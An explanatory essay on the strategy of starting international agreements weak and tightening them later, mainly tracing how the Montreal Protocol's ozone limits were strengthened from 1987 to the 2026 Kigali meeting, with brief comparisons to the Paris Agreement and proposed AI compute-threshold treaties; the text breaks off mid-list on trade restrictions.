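# Starting weak and strengthening later in international technology agreements

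## What the strategy claims and the treaty terms it uses

In the strategy of starting weak and strengthening later, governments deliberately begin an international agreement with modest duties. They expect to know more later, or to be willing to do more, so they include procedures for reviewing the duties and making them stricter. Megumi Seki, who was acting head of the UN's Ozone Secretariat when Mongabay interviewed her, calls this "start and strengthen". Most of the experience with it comes from environmental treaties, but it also appears in plans for artificial intelligence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Under several of these proposals, governments would revise the threshold regularly, in one case at least once a year.

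The results so far have been very different. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, first required countries to cut five industrial chemicals by half and freeze three others. It now controls about 100 ozone-depleting substances, and countries have phased out or are phasing out most of them. The climate pledges that governments made under the Paris Agreement in 2025 and 2026 left projected warming for 2100 unchanged from a year earlier, at 2.6°C, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Both treaties provide for regular review, so having a review clause can't explain the difference.

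### How states bind themselves

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a "convention", a "protocol" and an "agreement" can all be treaties if the parties meant to create legal duties. Governments that want to avoid such duties often call the document a "declaration", as they did at Rio in 1992.

The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* describes the usual steps for joining a treaty. Negotiators adopt a text, which fixes the wording, and governments then sign it. A signatory normally has no duty yet to carry out the treaty, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The full duty comes with ratification, when the state deposits a formal document of consent. The time between signing and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. There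 is generally no deadline for ratification, so a state can sign and never ratify.

Even then, the treaty may not apply yet. Entry into force is the date from which a treaty binds the states that have ratified it, and most treaties require a minimum number of ratifications first. The statute of the International Criminal Court needed 60. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until every state on a fixed list ratifies it, so any one of those states can keep it from binding anyone.

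Many treaties also have a clause that lets states withdraw, sometimes easily. One human rights protocol requires only three months' notice. If a treaty has no such clause, a state needs the consent of all the other parties, or it must show that the treaty implicitly allows withdrawal and give at least 12 months' notice. Easy withdrawal complicates a strategy of asking more of members later, because a member that dislikes a new rule can leave.

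How members take decisions matters just as much. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no party objects, so each party has a veto, while majority voting allows a decision to pass over a minority's objections. The ozone treaty combined the two. The original text, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), required the parties to try for consensus on tighter limits. If that failed, two-thirds of those present and voting could decide, provided they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An amending text published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, replaced the consumption test with a requirement for a majority of the developing countries with special status under the treaty and a majority of the other parties.

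Many environmental agreements come in two layers. A framework convention sets aims and creates institutions, and later agreements called protocols set out specific duties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was the framework for ozone, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Countries must ratify each layer separately.

The ozone treaty has two further tools:

- An adjustment changes the schedule for a substance that the treaty already controls, or the figure for how strongly that substance depletes ozone. It binds all parties, normally six months after they receive formal notice of it, and nobody has to ratify anything. A party that voted against it is bound too.
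- An amendment changes the treaty itself, for example by adding a new family of chemicals, and it binds only the states that ratify it. (Some other treaties let an amendment bind every party.)

In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties used both adjustments and an amendment. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the adjustments bound every party, while the amendment needed ratification. Amending the treaty is slower, and major producers may delay ratifying. In 2016 the parties agreed to an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. It entered into force in 2019. When Mongabay published its interview with Seki, the United States, China and India, all leading producers, had not yet ratified it.

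### Free-riding

Treaties of this kind face a basic difficulty that arises even with two countries. Suppose A and B can each cut a pollutant at a cost of 3. They share the same air, so each cut is worth 2 to A and 2 to B.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A does not cut | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by not cutting, whether B cuts (2 instead of 1) or doesn't (0 instead of −1). The same is true for B, so neither cuts and both get 0, although both would prefer the outcome where both cut and each gets 1. Benefiting from other countries' efforts without making one's own is called free-riding, and no world government exists to forbid it.

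A weak start reduces the incentive to free-ride. If the cut is a tenth of the size, and costs and benefits shrink in proportion, the gain from free-riding falls from 1 to 0.1. Some aid, embarrassment or a trade restriction might outweigh that. But the first tenth of a cut is usually the cheapest. If it costs the country making it 0.1 and brings every country 0.2, each country would make it without a treaty, so a treaty that requires only this much is easy to join but has no effect.

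Requiring a minimum number of ratifications before a treaty enters into force also helps. If the treaty binds nobody until both countries have ratified, A can't stay outside and benefit from B's cuts, because B makes none. The protection is weaker with many countries. A treaty normally stays in force even if departures take membership below the minimum, so a country can gain by leaving once the others are bound.

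### Four ways to be weak

"Weak" can mean at least four things, and they don't always go together.

The weakness in the two-country example is low depth. Depth is how far a treaty requires states to go beyond what they would have done without it. The text alone doesn't show how deep a treaty is, because a 50% cut is shallow if industry was about to make it anyway, and a freeze can be deep if use was growing fast.

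An agreement can also have too few members, or the wrong ones. Participation means how many of the states that matter have joined and stayed in, rather than the total number of members. The ozone treaties do well on both measures, since every country in the world has ratified them (UNEP, 2018). The later amendment on refrigerants had a worse start because the leading producers of those chemicals had not joined.

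Some agreements lack legal force. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers complain about this in AI governance, where many initiatives are voluntary commitments or broad principles.

The last weakness is poor monitoring, which leaves members unable to tell whether others are complying. The ozone treaty required each party to report its production, imports and exports every year. At first it had no procedure for dealing with violators, but it required the parties to work one out, and they adopted a detailed version in 1992.

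The 1987 ozone treaty required only modest cuts, but it was binding and required yearly data from the start. The nuclear test ban is close to the opposite, since it requires a great deal and sets conditions for entry into force that are very hard to meet. How hard an agreement is to strengthen also depends on the kind of weakness it has. An adjustment can tighten loose limits within months, but if the agreement has no legal force, governments have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, which is most of the work they put off the first time. A voluntary declaration is therefore a much riskier first step than a binding treaty with loose limits, even if both look equally modest when they are adopted.

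### The steps from a weak start to a strong rule

The strategy makes a causal claim, and the claim has five parts.

1. States join because the first duties cost them little. This fails if the states that matter stay out anyway.
2. Review produces evidence. The ozone treaty required the parties to assess its controls from 1990 and at least every four years after that, with help from expert panels on science, the environment, technology and economics. Review fails if members report poor data, or if the problem changes faster than the panels can report.
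3. A procedure turns the evidence into a stricter rule. This fails if one party can block the change, or if the change needs ratifications that never come. A procedure can also run backwards: the 1987 text let a two-thirds majority, representing two-thirds of consumption, cancel the planned 50% cut.
4. The parties want to use the procedure. Evidence of harm may not be enough if the remedy is expensive. Seki said of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals that without them "it wouldn't have worked".
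5. Members stay when the stricter rule starts to cost them something. The United States has formally left the Paris Agreement, and NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that its exit is one reason why the UN's warming estimate got worse.

A failure at any point can stop the process. Treaty drafters have a good deal of control over review and procedure because they can write both into the text. They have much less control over whether governments will want or accept stricter rules in ten years, so even a well-drafted treaty can stall.

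### Three rival positions

On the optimistic view, weak starts build the support that stronger rules need. Companies can see from even a modest first agreement which way the rules are heading, and those that invest in substitutes then have a reason to favour tighter limits. Officials meet regularly and learn to trust each other's figures. Seki's account of the ozone treaty fits this view. She says the treaty gave industry a stable framework for planning research, and she credits the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries paid developing countries' extra costs of phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals.

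Sceptics reply that agreements that start weak stay weak unless interests change, and that interests mostly change for reasons outside the treaty, such as a cheaper technology, a disaster that frightens voters, or a new government. In their view, the treaty then formalises a shift that was coming anyway, and its procedures save some time. Seki's remark about substitutes fits this view fairly well. If success depended on substitutes, the important question is whether the treaty brought them about or just coincided with their arrival.

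A harsher criticism is that weak starts can do damage. Diplomats and ministers have limited time and attention, and a signed agreement lets a government say that it has dealt with the matter. Companies may build plants that comply with the weak rule and then fight the stronger one. Where harm accumulates, lost years matter a great deal. Climate Action Tracker calculates that keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible would take emission cuts of around 4% a year until 2030, rising to around 9% a year between 2035 and 2050, and that each year of delay makes the path steeper. This is good evidence that delay makes the task much harder, but not that the Paris Agreement caused the delay. Showing that would require evidence that governments would have accepted a stronger agreement in 2015 if the weaker one had not been on offer.

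These positions can each be right about different treaties. Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether a treaty changes what its members want. The argument about damage depends on whether anything better was available at the time.

### What would count as success

The strategy succeeds if it leads to stricter controls than would have come without the weak start. Looking only at whether the rules got stricter can overstate or understate that success. The preamble to the 1987 ozone treaty notes that some national and regional controls on ozone-depleting chemicals already existed, so some of the later tightening might have happened without the treaty. Conversely, climate pledges that hardly improve may still be better than what governments would have done with no agreement.

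Headline figures can mislead for the same reason. UN News (2025) reported that the UN's projection of warming if countries fully met their pledges had fallen by 0.3°C in a year, but 0.1°C of that drop came from changes in method rather than pledges.

"Without the weak start" is also ambiguous. It could mean no agreement or a stronger agreement reached a few years later. A weak treaty may easily be better than no agreement but worse than the stronger, later one. Nobody can observe either alternative, so the evidence has to be indirect: what negotiators turned down in the first round, whether companies changed their investments before or after the rules tightened, and how countries outside the treaty behaved in the meantime.

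## How the ozone treaty was tightened, 1987 to 2026

The Montreal Protocol limits industrial chemicals that carry chlorine or bromine into the upper atmosphere. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and solvents, and halons, used to put out fires. Governments have tightened the limits and added more chemicals at a series of meetings. The dates below are for industrial countries unless a row mentions developing countries, which usually had about ten years longer.

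| Round | What governments added | Main phase-out date | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna 1985 | Framework for research and cooperation, with no limits on chemicals | None | New convention |
| Montreal 1987 | Limits on five CFCs and three halons | None; CFCs to fall by half from mid-1998 | New protocol |
| London 1990 | Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform; the Multilateral Fund | CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride 2000; methyl chloroform 2005 | Adjustment and amendment |
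| Copenhagen 1992 | HCFCs, HBFCs and methyl bromide; earlier dates for older entries | Halons 1994; CFCs 1996; HCFCs 2030 | Adjustment and amendment |
| Vienna 1995 | A phase-out of methyl bromide; HCFC dates for developing countries | Methyl bromide 2010; HCFCs in developing countries 2040 | Adjustment |
| Montreal 1997 | Earlier end to methyl bromide; licences for imports and exports | Methyl bromide 2005 | Adjustment and amendment |
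| Beijing 1999 | Bromochloromethane; limits on HCFC production | Bromochloromethane 2002 | Adjustment and amendment |
| Montreal 2007 | Faster HCFC cuts | 99.5% by 2020; in developing countries 97.5% by 2030 | Adjustment |
| Kigali 2016 | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | No full phase-out; cuts of 80% to 85% between 2036 and 2047 | Amendment |

HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons) deplete ozone less than CFCs, which they replaced in many products. HBFCs are related chemicals that contain bromine, and methyl bromide is a pesticide.

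After 1987, governments added each new family of chemicals through an amendment, often with a mild first limit, and then brought the dates forward through adjustments. In 1992 they agreed to a freeze on methyl bromide. In 1995 they set a phase-out date of 2010, and in 1997 they moved it to 2005. Governments have therefore used the strategy many times within one treaty, roughly once for each family. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* (Kaniaru, Shende and Zaelke) traces the phrase "start and strengthen" to Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme when governments negotiated the treaty.

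### The cuts already in the 1987 text

The 1987 Montreal Protocol was stronger than its reputation suggests. It required each industrial country to hold its yearly consumption of the five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Similar limits applied to production. For halons, the treaty required only a freeze, from 1992.

The treaty could not take effect with only minor consumers as members. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, notes that it needed at least 11 ratifications, from states with two-thirds of estimated world consumption. It met that condition and took effect on 1 January 1989.

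The 50% cut also had an unusual legal form that made it harder to cancel than to tighten. It would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties present and voting, representing two-thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided to stop it. Adopting a stricter limit by adjustment required the same share of votes, but those parties had to represent only half of total consumption.

A default like this can decide the outcome. Suppose that as 1998 approaches, governments with 40% of the votes and 40% of consumption want the cut, and the rest don't. The opponents fall short of the two-thirds they need to stop it, so the cut goes ahead. If the 1987 text had contained only the freeze and a promise to consider halving consumption later, the same supporters would need two-thirds of the votes to adopt the cut, and it would fail even though nobody's preferences had changed. More generally,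 a scheduled cut survives if its supporters hold more than a third of either votes or consumption, while an unscheduled one needs a large majority.

Nobody ever tested the clause, because the London adjustment of 1990 replaced it with a complete phase-out. It may still have affected the bargaining in London, because the 50% cut would have remained scheduled if the talks had failed. A government that preferred the freeze could not have kept it just by refusing to agree.

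The protection had a gap, though, because Article 2.9 allows "further adjustments and reductions", and an adjustment can apparently loosen a limit as well as tighten it. In London, the parties replaced the 20% cut due in July 1993 and let countries stay at the 1986 level until the end of 1994, in return for much deeper cuts afterwards (text reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The parties then agreed in Copenhagen to a 75% cut from January 1994, so the looser limit had little effect.

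Most of the weakness in the 1987 text lay outside the headline schedule. The text covered only eight chemicals. The Soviet Union won a concession to finish CFC plants already planned or under construction. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years before complying, and in the meantime they could raise consumption to 0.3 kilograms per person a year, or 300,000 tonnes for every billion people. By comparison, a country that made less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs a year counted as a small producer under the text.

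### What the 1987 cuts would have done alone

CFCs are stable enough to survive the slow rise to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then destroy more ozone. According to Gallagher, the common CFCs and halons last 75 to 110 years in the atmosphere. The damage therefore depends on how much has accumulated, and that amount shrinks only if less is emitted each year than breaks down.

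This is why halving consumption was not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the atmosphere already holds 20 years' worth of emissions at the 1986 rate, and that 1% of the stock breaks down each year. In the first year, breakdown removes a fifth of a year's emissions. If the world emits at half the 1986 rate, the stock still grows that year by three-tenths of a year's emissions. Growth then slows as the stock approaches 50 years' worth, two and a half times its starting size. Holding the stock at its starting size would take an 80% cut in emissions.

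When the parties to the treaty first met, in Helsinki in May 1989, they formally agreed that its controls were inadequate. Gallagher reports that even if every country joined and complied fully, experts expected chlorine and bromine to rise substantially and then settle at levels too high for the ozone layer to recover. The evidence at the meeting supported a total phase-out and controls on carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform as well. More than 80 governments, including some that had not joined the treaty, declared that they would phase out the original CFCs no later than 2000.

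The limits show how much the next two rounds tightened the treaty. Each figure is the most CFCs an industrial country could consume in a year, as a percentage of its 1986 consumption.

| Period | 1987 text | London 1990 | Copenhagen 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 1993 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| January 1997 to June 1998 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
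| July 1998 to December 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| From 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

From July 1993 to the end of 1999, the 1987 schedule would have allowed each country a total of 4.75 times its 1986 consumption. London reduced that to 2.95 times and Copenhagen to 1. After 2000 the gap grows every year, because the 1987 schedule goes on allowing half the 1986 level forever. (These are ceilings, and they leave out exceptions for essential uses and for supplies to developing countries. Actual consumption could be lower.)

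According to the projections from Helsinki, the 1987 cuts would have slowed the damage but not reversed it, so recovery depended on the later rounds. The negotiators did not necessarily know that the cuts were too small. Gallagher writes that models in 1987 suggested the controls would be enough to prevent substantial depletion. Within weeks of the signing, scientists found that year's ozone hole over Antarctica was the deepest yet. In 1988 an international panel linked ozone losses to CFCs and halons, and found that depletion was running much faster than the models had predicted. Tolba said in 1989 that with this knowledge "we would have drawn up a much stronger treaty". The treaty was partly a compromise and partly an honest estimate that turned out to be wrong, and the adjustment procedure could correct both.

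### From an expert report to a binding limit

The 2007 decision on HCFCs is a good example of how an adjustment works. It has four steps.

1. Experts assess the controls. Article 6 requires this at least every four years. By 2006 the treaty's technology panel was warning that HCFC use could pass 700,000 tonnes by 2015, more than four times the 163,000 tonnes it had projected in 1998. The scientific panel reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica would probably recover 15 years later than it had previously thought.
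2. A party proposes a change, and the treaty's secretariat circulates it at least six months before the meeting that will decide. In March 2007 nine countries, rich and poor, put forward six proposals. A working group discussed them in June.
3. The parties try for consensus, and they may vote if every effort at consensus fails. All 191 parties agreed on 22 September 2007.
4. The depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every party. The new limit binds them all six months later, unless the decision sets another date.

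This made the rule much tighter for developing countries. The old rule froze their HCFC consumption in 2016 and required no further cut until a complete phase-out in 2040, which allowed 24 years of consumption at the frozen level. The new schedule freezes consumption in 2013, then cuts it by 10% from 2015, 35% from 2020, 67.5% from 2025 and 97.5% from 2030. The total it allows until 2040 is less than 12 years of consumption at the new freeze level.

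In practice the last step takes longer than six months, because the six months begin only when the notice goes out. The London adjustments took a little over eight months from adoption to entry into force. The Copenhagen adjustments took about ten, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Since a proposal also needs six months' notice before the meeting, a government that wants a stricter limit should expect at least 14 to 16 months between its proposal and a binding rule.

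Countries then have to apply the limit at home, and some have arranged for that in advance. When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it defined the Montreal Protocol to include future adjustments. Kaniaru and colleagues describe this definition and also write that a party can opt out of an adjustment, but Article 2.9 of the protocol makes adjustments binding on all parties and contains no right to opt out.

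#### Who can block a decision

The consumption test in the 1987 voting rule let a handful of governments block an adjustment if they used most of the chemicals. The London change replaced it with two separate majorities, one of developing countries and one of industrial countries. This took power away from the largest users and gave each group a way to refuse limits that the other wanted. The separate majorities protect whichever group is smaller. If 140 developing countries and 50 industrial countries vote, a proposal needs 127 votes to reach two-thirds. Even if all 50 industrial countries support it, it also needs 77 developing countries, which is already a majority of the 140, so the separate test for developing countries has no effect. The test for industrial countries, however, lets 25 of them stop a proposal that the other 165 governments support.

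The parties appear never to have needed a vote on an adjustment, but the voting clause can still influence negotiations. Under a pure consensus rule, one reluctant government can keep the old limit by holding out. Article 2.9 lets the other parties outvote a lone objector and bind it to the result, so it does better to negotiate over the details. It is hard to tell how much this mattered for the ozone treaty, because a consensus looks the same whether or not the threat of a vote helped produce it.

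### New chemicals take longer

Adding new chemicals to the treaty requires an amendment, which states must ratify, while tightening limits on chemicals already covered requires only an adjustment, which they need not ratify. Governments adopted one of each in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustment, which tightened the limits on the original CFCs and halons, took effect for every party on 7 March 1991. The amendment, which added new chemicals, took effect on 10 August 1992, more than two years after adoption, and only for the states that had ratified it, which numbered 65 by the end of July 1993. The delay did little harm because the drafters had allowed for it. Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) gives January 1993 as the date of the first limits on the new chemicals.

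The slow part is getting the remaining countries to ratify. Governments agreed the Beijing amendment in 1999, but more than eight years later only 135 of the 191 parties had ratified it. The Kigali amendment needed just 20 ratifications to take effect and had them more than a year before it entered into force on 1 January 2019. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of 198 parties had ratified it by October 2026. The major producers that were missing when Seki spoke to Mongabay have since ratified. The 175 parties have over 92% of the world's population, which would be impossible without both China and India, and the United States has ratified too.

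Negotiating the Kigali amendment took seven years. In 2016 the world's HFC consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year, fast enough to double every five to seven years. Limits on HFCs began in 2019 for industrial countries and in 2024 for most developing countries, and they start in 2028 for the rest. World production and consumption peaked in 2023, about 14 years after negotiations began, and fell in 2024.

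Part of the reason it took so long is that HFCs don't damage the ozone layer. Governments were bringing a climate pollutant into an ozone treaty, which they justified with a clause in the Vienna Convention about wider effects on the environment. The treaty had also helped create the HFC problem, because companies turned to HFCs as CFCs and HCFCs were phased out, just as they had earlier turned to HCFCs. When a rule lists particular chemicals, companies can switch to unlisted ones, and governments then have to start the slow process again.

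The 1987 text may have let the parties add a chemical and set limits on it by a two-thirds vote, as Gallagher reads it, which would have been faster than ratifying an amendment. The London amendment deleted that provision. Governments were willing to let a majority tighten limits they had already accepted, but they kept the right to refuse limits on new chemicals. Once a state has ratified an amendment, later adjustments to the limits on the newly added chemicals bind it automatically. The parties added HCFCs by amendment in 1992, so they could speed up the phase-out in 2007 without another round of ratification.

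### Chemicals used to make other chemicals

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. But feedstocks, which are chemicals that a factory uses up in making other chemicals, have never counted towards each country's limit, because the treaty's definition of "production" excludes them. A company can still make carbon tetrachloride, for example, to convert into a refrigerant or a plastic.

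The exemption seemed reasonable when governments wrote it. Industry estimated that only about 0.5% of feedstocks leaked, and companies had a reason to prevent leaks, since leaks wasted material they had paid for. Experts also expected feedstock use to decline.

Neither assumption held. In April 2026, Stefan Reimann of the Swiss research institute Empa and an international team published a study of feedstocks in *Nature Communications*. Down To Earth (2026) quotes their finding that reported use of ozone-depleting feedstocks rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The team put typical leakage at about 3.6%. With use at 2.63 times its 2000 level and leakage at about seven times the assumed rate, emissions are around 19 times what someone in 2000 would have predicted from steady use and 0.5% leakage.

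The leakage estimate comes from measurements of the atmosphere. The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* describes how researchers there compared readings from a global monitoring network with computer models of how gases move through the air, and calculated how much factories must be releasing. The readings are more convincing than the old industry figure because they do not rely on companies or governments to report their own leaks.

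Winn (2026), in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*, sets out the three futures that the team compared:

- With no feedstock emissions at all, the ozone layer returns to its 1980 state in 2065.
- With leakage of 0.5% from 2025 onwards, it returns in 2066.
- With leakage continuing at 3.6%, it returns in 2073.

The uncertainty range for the delay is 6 to 11 years. The first two cases differ by only one year, so the exemption would have been nearly harmless if the original leakage estimate had been right. Total emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fall until 2050 in every case because other uses are still disappearing, but with continued high leakage they level off around 2045 and are down by only half by 2100. The projection also assumes that feedstock use follows recent trends, which becomes less certain further into the future.

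Expected recovery dates were already slipping before this study. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that the treaty's 2006 scientific assessment projected that chlorine in the stratosphere would return to its pre-1980 level in 2049, while the 2022 assessment projected 2066. Some of the change comes from revised models and better estimates of how long the chemicals last, and some comes from feedstocks and leaks from old equipment, both of which are legal.

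The parties had warning of the gap. The London amendment required them to report the amounts they used as feedstock every year. Soon after the 2007 decision, Kaniaru and colleagues pointed out that half of the world's HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, went to exempt industrial uses, and they called for regular mandatory reviews of such uses. Review produced data on these uses, but the parties did not close the gap.

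One reason is legal. An adjustment can change limits on production, but the treaty's definition of production excludes feedstocks. Including them would probably require an amendment to change the definition, which countries would then have to ratify. Some remedies would not need an amendment, such as a decision encouraging companies to control leaks. But the group that discussed feedstocks at the parties' November 2025 meeting could not reach agreement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The *Nature Communications* study came out five months later, and the main results that the Secretariat announced from the next meeting, in Kigali in November 2026, did not include a feedstock limit.

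Manufacturers use some of these feedstocks to make the refrigerants that replaced CFCs and HCFCs under the treaty, and others to make plastics, including polymers for electric car batteries. A strict limit on feedstocks would therefore affect products that governments want more of, which was much less true of aerosol cans.

### HFC-23 and the 2026 meeting in Kigali

The failure with HFC-23 is different, because the treaty already covers this gas. It forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, and Kaniaru and colleagues put its warming effect at 11,700 times that of carbon dioxide. Countries add up the emissions their factories report, but scientists who calculate emissions from the amount of gas in the air get a much higher figure. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, argues that this gap raises doubts about compliance with the Kigali amendment.

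Some emissions are missing from the reports used to check whether countries have met their limits, so a stricter limit would not solve this problem. Global measurements can prove that emissions are higher than countries report, but regional monitoring stations are needed to narrow down where they come from.

The parties took up both matters in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they adopted a decision on HFC-23 encouraging countries to share emissions data from atmospheric measurements voluntarily, and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. They discussed new monitoring stations, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on matters such as how host countries would operate them, and took no decision. They also failed to agree on better licensing and data reporting, and on action against illegal trade. A group at the 2025 meeting had not finished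 its work on strengthening the treaty's institutions, and the parties will return to the subject in 2027.

The parties did agree on $695 million for 2027 to 2029 for the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply. Of this, $360 million is new contributions and $335 million is left over from earlier years. The total is 28% smaller than the previous three-year package, which KT Press (2026) reports was a record $965 million. According to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026), the treaty's own technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion over the three years to meet their commitments. The agreed amount is between 41% and 57% of that.

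The Secretariat calls the package adequate, and the large amount left over gives that view some support. According to EIA, the United States argued repeatedly during the 2025 talks that the previous round had been too generous and that the fund was unlikely to approve much more than half of the money. If projects move slowly, new contributions would sit unspent for a while. But the commitments grow over these three years. A further group of developing countries must start limiting HCFCs' replacements, the HFCs, in 2028, and developing countries must bring their HCFC phase-out to 97.5% by 2030. If the panel's estimate is closer to the truth, the parties have set limits that some of them won't have the money to meet.

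## Why governments and industry agreed to tighter ozone controls

The adjustment procedure let governments tighten the ozone limits quickly, but it gave them no reason to do so. In 1987 the European Community wanted only to freeze CFC use. By 1990 it was asking for a clear timetable of further cuts, and in London it agreed to end CFC use by 2000. The procedure was the same in both years, so something else must have changed for governments and companies. Historians, economists and negotiators have pointed to new science, better substitutes, the threat of lost trade, and money for developing countries.

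### The ozone hole and the 1988 trends report

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone in 1974, and governments responded to it differently over the next ten years. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols. Most European governments adopted only voluntary codes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the European public was fairly indifferent to the issue and that companies with money at stake strongly influenced policy.

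In 1985 scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Ozone there had fallen by about 40% since 1957. The news caught the public's attention in a way the theory had not, and it helped start serious negotiations. But when governments signed the treaty in September 1987, scientists had not yet settled what was causing the hole.

In 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group set up by the American space agency NASA, blamed CFCs for ozone loss. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) dates the panel's report to 15 March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, so Sunstein is wrong to list it among the findings that prepared the way for the negotiations. The report can help explain the decisions to tighten controls in 1990 and 1992, but not the treaty itself.

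In July 1989 a scientific assessment from UNEP (1989) confirmed that chlorine and bromine chemicals were mainly responsible for the Antarctic ozone losses. It also reported that ozone over part of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 3% to 5% between 1969 and 1988. The northern decline probably mattered more to politicians, because most users of CFCs lived in the north and hardly anyone lived under the Antarctic hole.

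The timing fits the London decision well. Evidence of harm showed governments that the 1987 limits were too loose, but it didn't make tighter limits any cheaper.

### DuPont, ICI and the market for substitutes

In the 1970s a senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company endorsed an international freeze, and in 1988 it committed to phasing out production.

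Sunstein says the reasons for this change remain unclear, but he suggests several. DuPont may have worried about its public image, CFCs were not especially profitable, and American companies were ahead of their foreign rivals on substitutes. DuPont insisted that as many countries as possible join a phase-out, so that production would not move to countries outside it. The American lead on substitutes best explains this demand, because a company that cared only about its image could have stopped making CFCs on its own.

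Without a legal limit on ozone-depleting chemicals, buyers had little reason to choose substitutes. Robert Reinstein, a US trade negotiator who worked on the treaty, recalled in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the substitutes were more expensive and slightly less efficient. A refrigerator that used them needed thicker walls.

Suppose a kilogram of CFC costs $1 and a kilogram of substitute costs $3. Without a limit, nobody buys the substitute. If governments halve the supply of CFCs, users bid up their price. Users who can recycle CFCs or manage without them stop buying first. If demand still exceeds supply, the price keeps rising until it reaches $3, and then the substitute starts to sell. A company will build a plant to make the substitute only if it expects the limit to last long enough for sales to cover the cost of the plant.

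The economist Scott Barrett describes a repeating cycle in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009). Once companies had identified an alternative, governments could phase out the old chemical. Companies knew this, so they had a reason to look for the next alternative. Barrett also thinks the treaty benefited from luck, because the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements and so gained a new market as they lost the old one.

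Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the main British producer, is a better test of this account than DuPont. DuPont's position began to shift before there was a treaty, and US rules had already given American producers a reason to innovate. ICI had no substitutes ready in 1987, and the British government opposed strict limits partly to protect it. By 1990 ICI saw substitutes as a commercial opportunity. This change followed the international limit, as this account would lead us to expect, but it also followed the trends report, so we can't use this case to separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of the science.

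#### Engineers in the assessment

In October 1988, at an informal meeting in The Hague, governments set up a technical panel of government and industry experts to judge which chemicals the world could do without, and how soon. Its members came from the industries concerned, including those that used the chemicals, and from the bodies that set standards for them. Chemical producers could say what a replacement would cost, but an electronics company was more likely to know whether it could clean its chips another way. Many of the possible cuts in chemical use needed no new chemical. EPA's analysis, for instance, considered recycling, recovery and giving up some products.

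In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives this kind of assessment much of the credit for the later cuts. In a paper prepared for its 1989 meeting, UNEP warned that options for replacing CFCs and halons were developing so fast that estimates based on current knowledge might overstate the cost. Without such assessments, a government might have relied on a two-year-old estimate and refused cuts that were already affordable.

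Industry experts also sat behind the negotiators. In 1990, when governments were adding the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane (methyl chloroform) to the treaty, someone suggested covering every form of the molecule. Reinstein turned round to ask the experts, who told him that the 1,1,2 form did not affect ozone and had completely different uses.

This arrangement depends on industry wanting a solution, and many users of the pesticide methyl bromide did not want one. According to a blog post by Jehn, American farmers lobbied for exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", and they delayed its phase-out by several years. Research had already suggested that no such disruption would occur. The treaty's procedures were the same as for CFCs, but a politically powerful group of users wanted to keep methyl bromide.

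### Why staying outside was costly

Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Reinstein argued in Montreal for restrictions in three stages:

- The first stage was a ban on trade in the controlled chemicals themselves.
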